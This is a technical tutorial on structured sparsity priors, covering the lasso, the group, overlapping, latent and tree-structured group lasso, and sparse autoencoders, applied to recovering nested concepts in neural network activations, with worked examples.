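# Structured sparsity priors for recovering hierarchical concepts in neural representations

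## Sparse codes, groups and concept hierarchies

A structured sparsity prior is a penalty that encodes an assumption about which components of a signal occur together. Ordinary sparsity assumes only that a few of many candidate components are present at once. Structured sparsity adds rules about their combinations, such as that some components appear only as a group, or that one appears only when another does. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers developed most of these penalties around 2010 for tasks such as image denoising and gene network analysis.

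Interpretability research, the attempt to explain what neural networks compute, has a similar problem. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers at every layer, and researchers want to know which concepts that list encodes. Many concepts are nested. For example, every corgi is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Penalties designed for nested components might therefore help find these concepts, if the penalties' assumptions hold inside a language model.

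### Writing an activation as a sparse code

An activation is the vector $x$ of $d$ numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token or image patch. The model behind all the methods discussed here is

$$x = Da + \varepsilon .$$

The matrix $D$ is the dictionary. Each of its $p$ columns is a direction in activation space, called an atom, and ideally stands for one concept. The vector $a$ is the code, and its $p$ coefficients give the amount of each atom in $x$. The set of nonzero coefficients is the support of the code, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the atoms don't capture.

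The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations have this form. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three conditions: there are many more atoms than dimensions, the atoms are nearly orthogonal, and each code has at most $k$ nonzero entries, with $k$ far below $p$.

With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation, and only the sparsity condition can single one out. This can work in surprisingly few dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a case with a million concepts ($p$), 100 of them active at a time ($k$). Under classical theory for random dictionaries, nonlinear recovery methods need on the order of $k\log(p/k)$ dimensions, which is about 920 here if the unstated constant is one. The constant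 was nearer two in the paper's simulations, which would raise the requirement to roughly 1,840. Both figures are below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical transformer layer, whereas recovering the concepts with a linear map would take about 20,000.

The obvious way to find a sparse code is to penalize the number of nonzero coefficients, but that leads to a search over combinations that is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the lasso, which penalizes the sum of their absolute values:

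$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|x-Da\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|a_j| .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes the code. Raising $\lambda$ generally makes more coefficients exactly zero. For a fixed $D$ the problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

### Why a penalty acts as a prior

Suppose the entries of $\varepsilon$ are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that before seeing $x$ one believes each coefficient to follow a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $\exp(-|a_j|/b)$, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the most probable code given $x$ minimizes

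$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-Da\|_2^2+\frac1b\sum_j|a_j| .$$

Multiplying through by $\sigma^2$ gives the lasso with $\lambda=\sigma^2/b$. *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) has $2\sigma^2/b$ because it omits the factor of $1/2$ on the squared error. A narrow prior, which expresses a firm expectation that coefficients are small, corresponds to a heavy penalty.

The lasso penalty corresponds only loosely to a Laplace prior. A Laplace distribution almost never produces an exact zero, and *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) points out that the lasso is a poor way to estimate vectors that follow one. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) adds that a wrong prior need not lead to a wrong solution. It is safer to treat the penalty as a way to rank codes, preferring the one with the smallest penalty among those that reconstruct $x$ equally well.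 For structured sparsity, the important part of the derivation is the assumption that coefficients are independent. The lasso penalty is a sum with one term per coefficient, so whether "dog" is active does not change the penalty for activating "corgi".

### Soft-thresholding

Most algorithms for these problems alternate two moves, an ordinary gradient step on the reconstruction error and a shrinkage step for the penalty. The shrinkage step is the proximal operator. For a penalty $\Omega$ it maps a vector $u$ to the solution of

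$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\|u-v\|_2^2+\lambda\,\Omega(v),$$

that is, to a point close to $u$ that the penalty makes cheaper.

For the lasso the problem splits into one small problem per coefficient. Take the single number $u=3$ with $\lambda=1$. For positive $v$ the derivative of $\tfrac12(3-v)^2+v$ is $v-3+1$, which vanishes at $v=2$. For $u=0.6$ the same calculation gives $v=-0.4$, which contradicts the assumption that $v$ is positive. No negative $v$ does better, and the minimum sits at zero. In general,

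$$S_\lambda(u)=\operatorname{sign}(u)\,\max(|u|-\lambda,\,0).$$

This operation, called soft-thresholding, sets numbers within $\lambda$ of zero to zero and moves all others toward zero by $\lambda$. The exact zeros come from the kink in the absolute value. Shrinking the remaining numbers introduces bias, since the 3 is now a 2.

A full lasso solver called ISTA starts from $a=0$ and repeats

$$a\leftarrow S_{\lambda/L}\!\left(a+\tfrac1L D^\top(x-Da)\right),$$

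where $1/L$ is a step size small enough to guarantee progress. FISTA is an accelerated version of the same procedure.

### The group lasso

The simplest structured penalty deals with coefficients that belong together. Sprechmann, Ramírez and colleagues (2010), in *C-HiLasso*, use the example of recorded music: each instrument has its own set of atoms, only a few instruments play at any moment, and the listener wants to know which. Divide the $p$ coefficients into disjoint groups, one per instrument, and write $a_g$ for the coefficients in group $g$. The group lasso solves

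$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|x-Da\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{g}w_g\|a_g\|_2 .$$

The weights $w_g$ are often the square roots of the group sizes, since a large group would otherwise have a large norm merely by having many members. If every group has one member, the formula reduces to the lasso.

Its proximal operator treats each group as soft-thresholding treats a number:

$$u_g\ \mapsto\ \max\!\left(1-\frac{\lambda w_g}{\|u_g\|_2},\,0\right)u_g .$$

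When $\lambda w_g=1$, the pair $(3,4)$ has norm 5 and shrinks by a fifth to $(2.4,\,3.2)$. The pair $(0.6,\,0.6)$ has norm 0.85, which is below the threshold, so it becomes $(0,\,0)$. For the pair $(3,\,0.5)$, ordinary soft-thresholding at 1 would set the 0.5 to zero, but the group version gives about $(2.0,\,0.34)$ because the large coefficient raises the pair's norm above the threshold.

The group lasso sets whole groups of coefficients to zero, but the code inside an active group is usually dense. This is because the Euclidean norm of a group has a kink only where all its coefficients are zero, so the penalty does not favor setting individual coefficients to zero in an active group. Sprechmann and colleagues restored sparsity inside groups by adding the lasso penalty as a second term, so that few groups are active and each uses few of its atoms.

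### Sparse autoencoders

Running an iterative solver for every token becomes expensive when the tokens number in the billions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this by training a small network, the encoder, to output the code in a single pass, while learning the dictionary at the same time. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the two halves are

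$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b_0)+b_1\big),\qquad \hat x=Da+b_0,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and $W$, $D$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are all learned. Training minimizes $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$, the lasso objective up to a factor, averaged over a large sample of activations. The atoms need a fixed length. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, normalized theirs because the network could otherwise lower the penalty for free, by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients.

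If ISTA starts at zero and allows only nonnegative coefficients, its first iteration computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x/L-\lambda/L)$. This is an SAE encoder whose weights are the transposed dictionary, scaled by $1/L$, and whose negative bias acts as the threshold. Such an SAE therefore performs one step of lasso optimization with adjustable parameters, and its codes can be worse than those that many steps would find. Researchers call this shortfall the amortization gap.

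Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classical dictionary-learning methods in *Towards Monosemanticity* before settling on the SAE. They chose it partly for scale, since they trained on 8 billion activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and extract features that the language model, which is built from single-pass layers, cannot access.

The L1 penalty shrinks the values it keeps, as it does in the lasso. Gao and colleagues removed this shrinkage by using a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training on reconstruction error alone. Given encoder outputs of 3, 1.2 and 0.6, soft-thresholding at 1 returns 2, 0.2 and 0, while TopK with $k=2$ returns 3, 1.2 and 0. They used the method to train a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations. A third variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold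 for each atom and leaves values above it unchanged. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

L1, TopK and a plain count of active atoms all measure sparsity by how many coefficients are active or how large they are, regardless of which ones they are. A code that uses "corgi" and "dog" is therefore as sparse as one with the same coefficients on "corgi" and "tax law". *Tree SAE* (2026) attributes standard SAEs' imperfect recovery of features partly to this treatment of features as an independent set.

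Mencattini and colleagues found that the usual objective similarly ignores how positions relate to each other. It is a sum over tokens, or over patches in a vision model, so shuffling an image's patches leaves it unchanged. They added a term that favors shared concepts between neighboring patches, and recovery of the true concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Because they built that spatial structure into the synthetic data, the experiment is good evidence that a matching prior helps, but it cannot show which prior matches the concepts of a language model.

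### The hierarchy rule and two examples

For nested concepts the natural constraint is the hierarchy rule: a child feature is active only if its parent is active. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, write it for a tree of atoms as

$$a_j\neq0\ \Rightarrow\ a_k\neq0\ \text{ for every ancestor } k \text{ of } j .$$

The equivalent negative form is more useful for building penalties: if an atom is inactive, so are all its descendants.

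The first running example is a tree in which "animal" is the parent of "dog" and "dog" is the parent of "corgi". Three features have eight possible supports, of which the rule allows four: none, animal alone, animal with dog, or all three. A token about a corgi should have all three atoms in its code, with the "corgi" atom adding only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

In the second example, the concept "penguin" has two parents, "bird" and "swimmer". Neither parent contains the other, since sparrows do not swim and trout are not birds, so the hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) rather than a tree. If "penguin" requires both parents, the rule permits five of the eight supports, excluding those in which "penguin" appears without "bird" or without "swimmer". A weaker rule that requires at least one parent would permit seven. The two rules are equivalent for a tree, but a DAG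 requires a choice between them. The stricter rule fits this example because a penguin is both a bird and a swimmer.

Disjoint groups cannot express either example. Putting animal, dog and corgi in a single group forces them to be active or inactive together, which leaves no code for a poodle. Separate groups lose the connection between the three concepts, so the groups have to overlap. An ordinary sparsity penalty also works against the hierarchy, because it usually penalizes three active atoms more than one. When the dictionary is learned, training can reduce the penalty by adding the "dog" direction to the "corgi" atom and leaving the "dog" atom inactive on corgis, a failure known as feature absorption.

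### Three levels of unknowns

How hard it is to recover such a hierarchy depends on what is already known. In the easiest case, the dictionary and the groups are given and only the code is missing. Denoising an image with wavelets is an example, since the wavelets and their tree are standard. With a lasso or group lasso penalty, the problem is convex, and the mathematical question is when the solution has the right support. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this code-level identifiability and distinguish it from whether the data determine the dictionary.

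When the dictionary must be learned along with the codes, the problem is no longer convex. Bach and colleagues note that no known algorithm guarantees the best solution in general, whatever the penalty, and the usual practice is to update codes and dictionary in turn and accept a local minimum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how much this hurts recovery on synthetic data with up to 10,000 concepts, using a score that equals 1 when a method recovers the concepts up to order and scale. FISTA scored at least 0.95 at every size when given the true dictionary, but only about 0.3 at the largest size when it had to learn the dictionary. SAEs also did poorly, and replacing their encoders with FISTA while keeping their dictionaries made no meaningful difference, so the errors came mainly from the dictionary atoms.

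Evidence from real language models is less clear-cut. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments in which extra solver steps on a fixed SAE dictionary improved reconstruction but barely changed how well the features predicted labels. It also reviews experiments on the small model Pythia-160M in which better inference gave more selective features. Nobody knows a language model's true dictionary, so the features can't be scored against it.

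A tree specified in advance can still help when the dictionary is unknown. Jenatton and colleagues chose the number of levels and the number of children at each node, then learned a dictionary atom for each node, using image patches in one case and text documents in another. For the documents, this produced a hierarchy of topics, and training determined which topic each node represented.

In the hardest case, which is also the usual one in interpretability, both the dictionary and the groups are unknown, whereas most of the classical theory assumes that both are fixed in advance. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have specified beforehand. A researcher who cannot list the concepts cannot lay out their tree either. The atoms and groups also depend on each other, because a group is a set of atoms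 and the groups in the penalty influence which atoms training finds. *Tree SAE* learns both together by assigning parents and children during training.

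## Overlapping groups and the two penalties built on them

Two established penalties extend the group lasso to overlapping groups, and they treat a shared coefficient in opposite ways. The overlapping group lasso allows a coefficient to be nonzero only if every group containing it is active, while the latent group lasso requires only one of them to be active. Both penalties take the dictionary and the groups as given.

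### The overlapping group lasso

The overlapping group lasso keeps the formula of the ordinary group lasso,

$$\Omega_{\text{over}}(a)=\sum_{g}w_g\|a_g\|_2 ,$$

and lets the groups share members. Take seven coefficients and three groups in a row:

$$g_1=\{1,2,3\},\qquad g_2=\{3,4,5\},\qquad g_3=\{5,6,7\}.$$

Each norm has its kink where its whole group is zero, so the penalty removes whole groups. If it removes $g_1$ and $g_3$, only coefficient 4 of the middle group is left, because coefficient 3 also belongs to $g_1$ and coefficient 5 to $g_3$. Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, attribute the confusion to the habit of saying that the group lasso selects groups. Its kinks only set groups to zero. When the groups are disjoint, this leaves the other groups whole, so the difference is easy to miss.

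In general, if $\mathcal G_0$ is the collection of removed groups, the support is the complement of their union:

$$\operatorname{supp}(a)=\Big(\bigcup_{g\in\mathcal G_0}g\Big)^{c}.$$

Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) proved this under mild conditions in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*. Let $k$ be the largest number such that any $k$ atoms are linearly independent, and suppose $x$ has a continuous probability distribution. Then, with probability one, every solution with fewer than $k$ nonzero coefficients has a zero set that is a union of groups. For atoms in general position, $k$ equals the dimension $d$, so a code with a hundred active atoms in 4,096 dimensions is well below this limit. The result holds for any positive weights.

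Each possible zero set is a union of groups, so the possible zero sets are closed under union. The possible supports are their complements and are therefore closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of two possible supports is also possible. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach used this property to design groups from the supports one wants to permit. They take the complement of each support and discard every complement that is a union of smaller ones. The remaining complements are the groups.

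For example, suppose the coefficients form a sequence and only unbroken runs should be active. The recipe gives all initial and final segments as groups. With seven coefficients, removing $\{1,2\}$ and $\{6,7\}$ leaves $\{3,4,5\}$. For $p$ coefficients, these $2(p-1)$ groups generate on the order of $p^2$ supports. The recipe is slow when the family of supports is large, because its running time grows with the square of the number of zero sets, which can be exponential in $p$.

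If the true support is not in the family, the penalty can avoid losing a true coefficient only by keeping a larger support. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach call the smallest support in the family that contains the true support its hull. The hull can be much larger than the true support. For example, if the true support is $\{3,4,5\}$, each of the three groups $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ contains at least one true coefficient, so the penalty can't remove any group without losing one, and the hull is all seven coefficients.

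### The latent group lasso

Obozinski and colleagues needed the opposite behavior. In their main application the coefficients belong to genes and the groups are biological pathways, and a gene may take part in several pathways. They wanted to keep whole pathways, including the genes that a discarded pathway shares with a retained one. They therefore wrote the code as a sum of latent vectors, one for each group, and put the penalty on those:

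$$\Omega_{\text{lat}}(a)=\min\Big\{\sum_g w_g\|v^{(g)}\|_2\ :\ \sum_g v^{(g)}=a,\quad \operatorname{supp}(v^{(g)})\subseteq g\Big\}.$$

The vector $v^{(g)}$ has $p$ entries, but only those in $g$ may be nonzero. If $v^{(g_1)}$ and $v^{(g_3)}$ are zero in the three-group example, the code equals $v^{(g_2)}$, and coefficients 3, 4 and 5 all remain nonzero. The support is then the union of the active groups, provided the weights allow that combination.

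| Active groups | Support, overlapping group lasso | Support, latent group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| $g_2$ | 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| $g_1$ and $g_2$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| $g_1$ and $g_3$ | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| all three | all seven | all seven |

Apart from the empty support and the full one, the two penalties have no support in common here, although they use the same groups.

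The latent group lasso is also an ordinary group lasso in disguise. Write $D_g$ for the atoms in group $g$. Then

$$Da=\sum_g D_g\,v^{(g)}_g ,$$

which is what one would get by placing $D_{g_1}$, $D_{g_2}$ and $D_{g_3}$ side by side in a wider dictionary. In the example this dictionary has nine columns, with atoms 3 and 5 appearing twice. Its groups are disjoint, since each copy belongs to one group, and any group lasso solver will work on it. The theory does not carry over so easily. Duplicate columns are linearly dependent, and standard recovery results for the group lasso do not allow that.

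In a simulation, Obozinski and colleagues arranged 82 coefficients in ten groups of ten, with neighboring groups sharing two members, and made groups 4 and 5 the true support. They fitted models to 100 random training sets. With 50 observations, the latent group lasso found exactly the right support in up to 92% of runs, depending on $\lambda$, while the lasso never found it. With 100 observations, the latent group lasso found it in more than 99% of runs over more than a third of the range of $\lambda$. The test favored the latent group lasso because its penalty used the same groups that were used to generate the data.

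Neither penalty's proximal operator generally has a simple formula like soft-thresholding. For the latent group lasso, the simplest method cycles through the groups, subtracting the other groups' latent vectors from the input and applying group soft-thresholding to the remainder. *A first-order optimization algorithm for statistical learning with hierarchical sparsity structure* (Zhang, Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh, 2020) replaces this sequential procedure with one that can update groups in parallel, and proves that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. For overlapping groups, *Network Flow Algorithms for Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2010) uses the largest absolute value in each group instead of the group's Euclidean norm. This version still sets groups to zero, and a network-flow algorithm computes its proximal operator exactly in polynomial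 time.

### Two groups that share one coefficient

The smallest interesting case has three coefficients and the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, both with weight 1. Coefficients 1 and 3 each belong to one group, so the only choice is how to divide $a_2$. Give $t$ to the first group and $a_2-t$ to the other. The cost is

$$\sqrt{a_1^2+t^2}+\sqrt{a_3^2+(a_2-t)^2}.$$

One can find the minimum by drawing a picture. The first term is the length of a segment that runs $|a_1|$ across and $t$ up, and the other term is the length of a segment that runs $|a_3|$ across and $a_2-t$ up. Laid end to end, they lead from the origin to the point $(|a_1|+|a_3|,\,a_2)$. The shortest route is a straight line, and so

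$$\Omega_{\text{lat}}(a)=\big\|\big(a_2,\ |a_1|+|a_3|\big)\big\|_2 .$$

The route is straight when the segments have the same slope, so the groups divide $a_2$ in the ratio $|a_1|:|a_3|$. For $a=(1,4,2)$, the penalty is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$, and the latent vectors are $(1,\tfrac43,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac83,2)$. The overlapping group lasso gives $\sqrt{17}+\sqrt{20}\approx8.6$ for the same code because it counts $a_2$ in full in both groups.

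The difference affects which coefficients can be added with little increase in the penalty. The code $(3,0,0)$ has a penalty of 3 in both cases. Changing the shared coefficient to 4 raises the latent penalty to 5 and the overlapping penalty to $5+4=9$. The overlapping group lasso therefore favors codes in which only coefficient 1 or only coefficient 3 is active, while the latent group lasso favors codes with support $\{1,2\}$ or $\{2,3\}$.

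### When the support is known but the active groups are not

The support determines which groups are active when the groups are disjoint, but it may not when they overlap. Obozinski and colleagues call the set of groups with nonzero latent vectors the group-support. If several decompositions achieve the minimum, the group-support includes every group whose latent vector is nonzero in at least one of them.

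A code can be ambiguous even with two groups. If $a=(0,4,0)$, the whole support lies in the overlap, and any division of the 4 between the groups gives a total penalty of 4. Longer chains of overlaps cause more serious problems.

The groups $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ form a cycle. Suppose each again has weight 1 and the code is $(1,1,1)$. Any two groups cover the support, with a smallest penalty of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx2.24$. Using all three, with each group contributing a half at both of its positions, lowers the penalty to $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$. The decomposition with the smallest penalty is unique, but it uses three groups where two would cover the support. The extra group drops out only when one coefficient is at least as large as the other two together. In a cycle of three, the decomposition is unique for every code with more than one nonzero coefficient.

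When four groups form a cycle, the decomposition may no longer be unique. For example, coefficients 1 and 2 could form the top row of a square and 3 and 4 the bottom row, with the two rows and two columns as the groups. The code $(1,1,1,1)$ then has a penalty of $2\sqrt2$ whether only the rows are active or only the columns are, and any weighted average of these two decompositions has the same penalty. Obozinski and colleagues proved that the decomposition in this arrangement is never unique when all four coefficients are nonzero. They concluded that it is usually not unique for general groups.

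Part of the problem comes from convexity. A penalty that added up the weights of the active groups, ignoring the sizes of their latent vectors, would favor the set of groups that covers the support with the smallest total weight. The latent group lasso is a convex relaxation of that penalty, as the lasso is of counting nonzero coefficients, and the relaxation introduces the unnecessary third group.

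Solving the discrete problem directly would avoid that side effect, but Baldassarre, Bhan and colleagues (2013) showed in *Group-Sparse Model Selection* that finding the best approximation with a limited number of groups is NP-hard in general. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for groups whose overlaps form no cycle. The row $g_1,g_2,g_3$ has no cycle, but adding coefficient 2 to $g_3$ would create one. In the square, even an exact search can't choose between the two rows and the two columns, because both covers are equally small.

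The ambiguity matters most when a concept is a group of atoms, as a pathway is a group of genes, because two decompositions of the same code are then two different interpretations of it. It matters less when every concept has its own atom and the groups only express rules about combinations, since the support already lists the active concepts.

### Why the weights matter

With disjoint groups, the weights mainly correct for differences in group size. In the latent group lasso, they also determine which groups can become active, and therefore which supports the method can recover.

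A group nested inside a larger one needs a smaller weight than the larger group. If $g$ lies inside $h$ and $w_g\ge w_h$, anything in $v^{(g)}$ can move to $v^{(h)}$ without increasing the penalty, so $g$ is unnecessary. Obozinski and colleagues proved that in a denoising problem with only these two groups, where the dictionary is the identity matrix, $g$ almost surely never enters the group-support. If the true support is exactly $g$, the method never finds it, however strong the signal.

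The larger group's weight can't be too big either. Suppose some smaller groups $h$ together cover $g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, dividing a code $a_g$ supported on $g$ among them gives a penalty of at most $\sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2}\;\|a_g\|_2$. If $w_g$ exceeds that square root, dividing the code always gives a smaller penalty than using $g$, so $g$ is never active. For weights that depend only on the group size $k$, these limits suggest $w_k=k^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and $\tfrac12$.

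Even in that range, some unions of groups may be impossible to select. Take the groups $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, with weight 1 for the single coefficients and $w$ for the triple. The code $(1,1,0)$ has penalty 2 if it uses the two single groups and $w\sqrt2$ if it uses the triple, so the triple gives the smaller penalty when $w<\sqrt2$. Obozinski and colleagues proved that below this value, no code has exactly two of the single groups as its group-support. The threshold corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.32.

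For some collections of groups, no weights work for every support. Their example is $A=\{1,2,3\}$, $B=\{3,4\}$ and $C=\{2,3,4\}$:

- $B$ lies inside $C$, so it needs the smaller weight, $w_B<w_C$.
- A code with support $C$ may have nearly all its size in coefficient 2, which $A$ also contains. To keep $A$ inactive on every such code, $w_A\ge w_C$.
- A code with support $A$ may have nearly all its size in coefficient 3, which $B$ also contains. To keep $B$ inactive, $w_B\ge w_A$.

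Together these give $w_B\ge w_A\ge w_C>w_B$, which is impossible.

Noise also affects the choice of weights. If $k$ coefficients contain only independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their squared norm is about $k\sigma^2$, with fluctuations on the order of $\sqrt k\,\sigma^2$. Obozinski and colleagues therefore suggested $w_k=\sqrt{k+c\sqrt k}$, with the constant $c$ large enough that groups of any size rarely become active by chance. They describe the argument as heuristic. It assumes an identity dictionary and largely ignores the overlaps between groups. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions violates the first assumption.

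### Encoding a hierarchy with either penalty

For general groups the two penalties produce different supports, but either can enforce a hierarchy with suitable groups. Yan and Bien (2015), in *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling*, derive these groups from two equivalent forms of the hierarchy rule. In the first, an inactive node has only inactive descendants. The overlapping group lasso sets groups to zero, so it enforces this form with a group for each node that contains the node and all its descendants. In the second, an active node has only active ancestors. The latent group lasso keeps groups nonzero, so it enforces this form with a group for each node that contains the node and all its ancestors.

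For the chain from animal to dog to corgi, the descendant groups are {animal, dog, corgi}, {dog, corgi} and {corgi}. Removing {dog, corgi} leaves animal alone. The ancestor groups are {animal}, {animal, dog} and {animal, dog, corgi}. Activating {animal, dog} includes animal and dog but not corgi. Either way, the possible supports are the four that the rule allows.

The same construction works for a DAG. In the penguin example, the descendant groups are {penguin}, {bird, penguin} and {swimmer, penguin}. The recipe for designing groups gives the same three if we take the complements of the five permitted supports, then discard the empty set and the set of all three concepts, which is a union of the other groups. The ancestor groups are {bird}, {swimmer} and {bird, swimmer, penguin}, and their unions are the same five supports.

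If all three ancestor groups in the animal chain have weight 1, the largest can replace the other two without increasing the penalty, which then reduces to $\|a\|_2$. That norm has a kink only where the whole code is zero, so the penalty no longer encodes the hierarchy. Setting each weight to the square root of its group's size avoids this.

With the penguin groups, a token about a duck should activate "bird" and "swimmer" but not "penguin". By the bound for pairs of single groups, this is possible only if the weight of {bird, swimmer, penguin} is at least $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ times that of the single groups. This ratio is 1.73 with square-root weights but only 1.32 with fourth-root weights ($\gamma=\tfrac14$). With fourth-root weights, the large group is therefore active on every token that involves both parents, and the proximal operator shrinks any nonzero input to the penguin coefficient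 but does not set it to zero. The noise-based weights have the same problem when $c$ is above about 3.7. The overlapping group lasso avoids it because its family of supports does not depend on the weights.

Yan and Bien found that researchers in several areas of statistics had used one penalty or the other for hierarchies without discussing the choice, and that the overlapping group lasso was more common. A recent example is *Subspace decompositions for association structure learning in multivariate categorical response regression* (2024), which groups each effect with all the higher-order effects that include it. The choice matters because the two penalties shrink coefficients differently, even though they allow the same supports. The overlapping group lasso shrinks deep nodes more because they appear in more norms.

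One could instead impose the rule exactly by giving each parent a binary switch that must be on before its child can be nonzero. Zhang and colleagues note that the best solution is then generally hard to find for large DAGs, which is the main reason to use a convex penalty.

### All parents or any parent

Both constructions allow "penguin" to be active only when "bird" and "swimmer" are both active. Zhang and colleagues call this strong hierarchy, and they call it weak hierarchy when one active parent is enough. The weak rule permits seven supports, all except "penguin" alone.

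No choice of groups makes the overlapping group lasso follow the weak rule exactly. The rule permits {bird, penguin} and {swimmer, penguin} but forbids their intersection, {penguin}. The supports of the overlapping group lasso are closed under intersection, so any groups that allow the first two supports also allow {penguin}. Groups that allow every support the rule permits therefore allow all eight, as the plain lasso does.

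The latent group lasso can express the weak rule, because the seven supports are closed under union. It needs a group for each parent and one for each parent–child pair:

| Penalty | Groups | Possible nonempty supports | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | {penguin}, {bird, penguin}, {swimmer, penguin} | bird; swimmer; bird and swimmer; all three | All parents |
| Latent | {bird}, {swimmer}, {bird, swimmer, penguin} | bird; swimmer; bird and swimmer; all three | All parents |
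| Latent | {bird}, {swimmer}, {bird, penguin}, {swimmer, penguin} | every combination except penguin alone | Any parent |
| Latent | {penguin}, {bird, penguin}, {swimmer, penguin} | penguin; bird and penguin; swimmer and penguin; all three | Hierarchy reversed |

The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to use the descendant groups with the latent penalty. Those groups are right for the overlapping group lasso, but with the latent penalty they reverse the hierarchy, so that "penguin" can be active alone and "bird" can be active only with "penguin". Using ancestor groups with the overlapping penalty reverses the hierarchy in the same way.

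In a deeper DAG, the weak rule needs one latent group for every path from a root to a node, so that an active node always has at least one complete line of active ancestors. The number of these paths can grow exponentially with depth, whereas the strong rule needs only one group per node.

Statisticians have mostly studied the two rules in regression models with interactions, where the product $X_1X_2$ is a child of the variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012) handles both rules by adding convex constraints to the lasso, which avoids listing paths. *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (2013) enforces the strong rule by putting each interaction in a group with copies of both its variables, then solving an ordinary group lasso without overlaps.

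There is a good argument for the strong rule in that setting. Shifting the origin of $X_1$ by replacing it with $X_1+c$ changes the product $X_1X_2$ to $X_1X_2+cX_2$, which adds a separate $X_2$ term. A model with the interaction but without $X_2$ therefore makes sense only for one choice of origin. This argument depends on the child being a product of its parents, and a "penguin" atom has no comparable relation to the atoms for "bird" and "swimmer".

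For concepts, the choice of rule has to depend on what they mean. The strong rule suits "penguin", but an atom for the word "court", which is active in text about tennis and in text about law, would need the weak rule. Under the strong rule it could be active only when "tennis" and "law" were active together, and few tokens involve both.

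## The tree-structured group lasso and its algorithm

General overlapping groups need an iterative algorithm to compute the proximal operator, but when the groups form a tree, a single pass over them computes it exactly, in time roughly linear in the number of coefficients. One drawback for concept recovery is that the penalty shrinks specific concepts more than general ones. Its hierarchy rule can also fail when codes must be non-negative, as they are in most sparse autoencoders.

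### Groups that form a tree

A collection of groups is tree-structured if every coefficient belongs to at least one group and any two groups are either disjoint or nested. The groups {animal, dog, corgi}, {dog, corgi} and {corgi} meet this definition. The penguin groups don't, because {bird, penguin} and {swimmer, penguin} share a member and neither contains the other.

Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009) introduced the penalty for such groups in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*. It is the overlapping group lasso with one descendant group for each node. Jenatton and colleagues note that it extends to several separate trees and to nodes with more than one atom or none. A dictionary that covers both animals and tax law would need separate trees.

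To see why these groups suit a hierarchy, suppose the penalty just counted the groups that contain a nonzero coefficient. "Corgi" belongs to three groups, so the penalty for activating it alone would be 3. Activating its parents, "dog" and "animal", as well would not increase the penalty.

The count is not convex, so the tree penalty uses norms instead. For a parent coefficient $a_1$ and a child coefficient $a_2$, the group containing both contributes $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}$. If the child is active, this expression is flat in $a_1$ at $a_1=0$, with no kink to hold the parent at zero, so even a small nonzero gradient from the data-fitting term makes the parent active. The child also has its own group, whose norm $|a_2|$ has a kink at zero, so the child can be inactive while the parent is active.

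### One pass from the leaves to the root

For an input vector $u$, Jenatton and colleagues compute the output $v$ of the proximal operator as follows:

1. Set $v=u$.
2. Order the groups so that each one comes after all the groups inside it. This puts the leaves first and the root last.
3. Go through the groups once in that order, applying group soft-thresholding with threshold $\lambda w_g$ to the current values $v_g$.

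The final $v$ is the exact solution after only one pass. To see why, we can split the total change $u-v$ into one part per group. At the optimum, the part for group $g$ has length $\lambda w_g$ and points in the same direction as $v_g$ if $v_g$ is nonzero, and has length at most $\lambda w_g$ if $v_g$ is zero. Each shrinkage step makes this condition true for its own group. The condition stays true because a later step for a larger group multiplies all of $v_g$ by the same number, which changes its length but not its direction.

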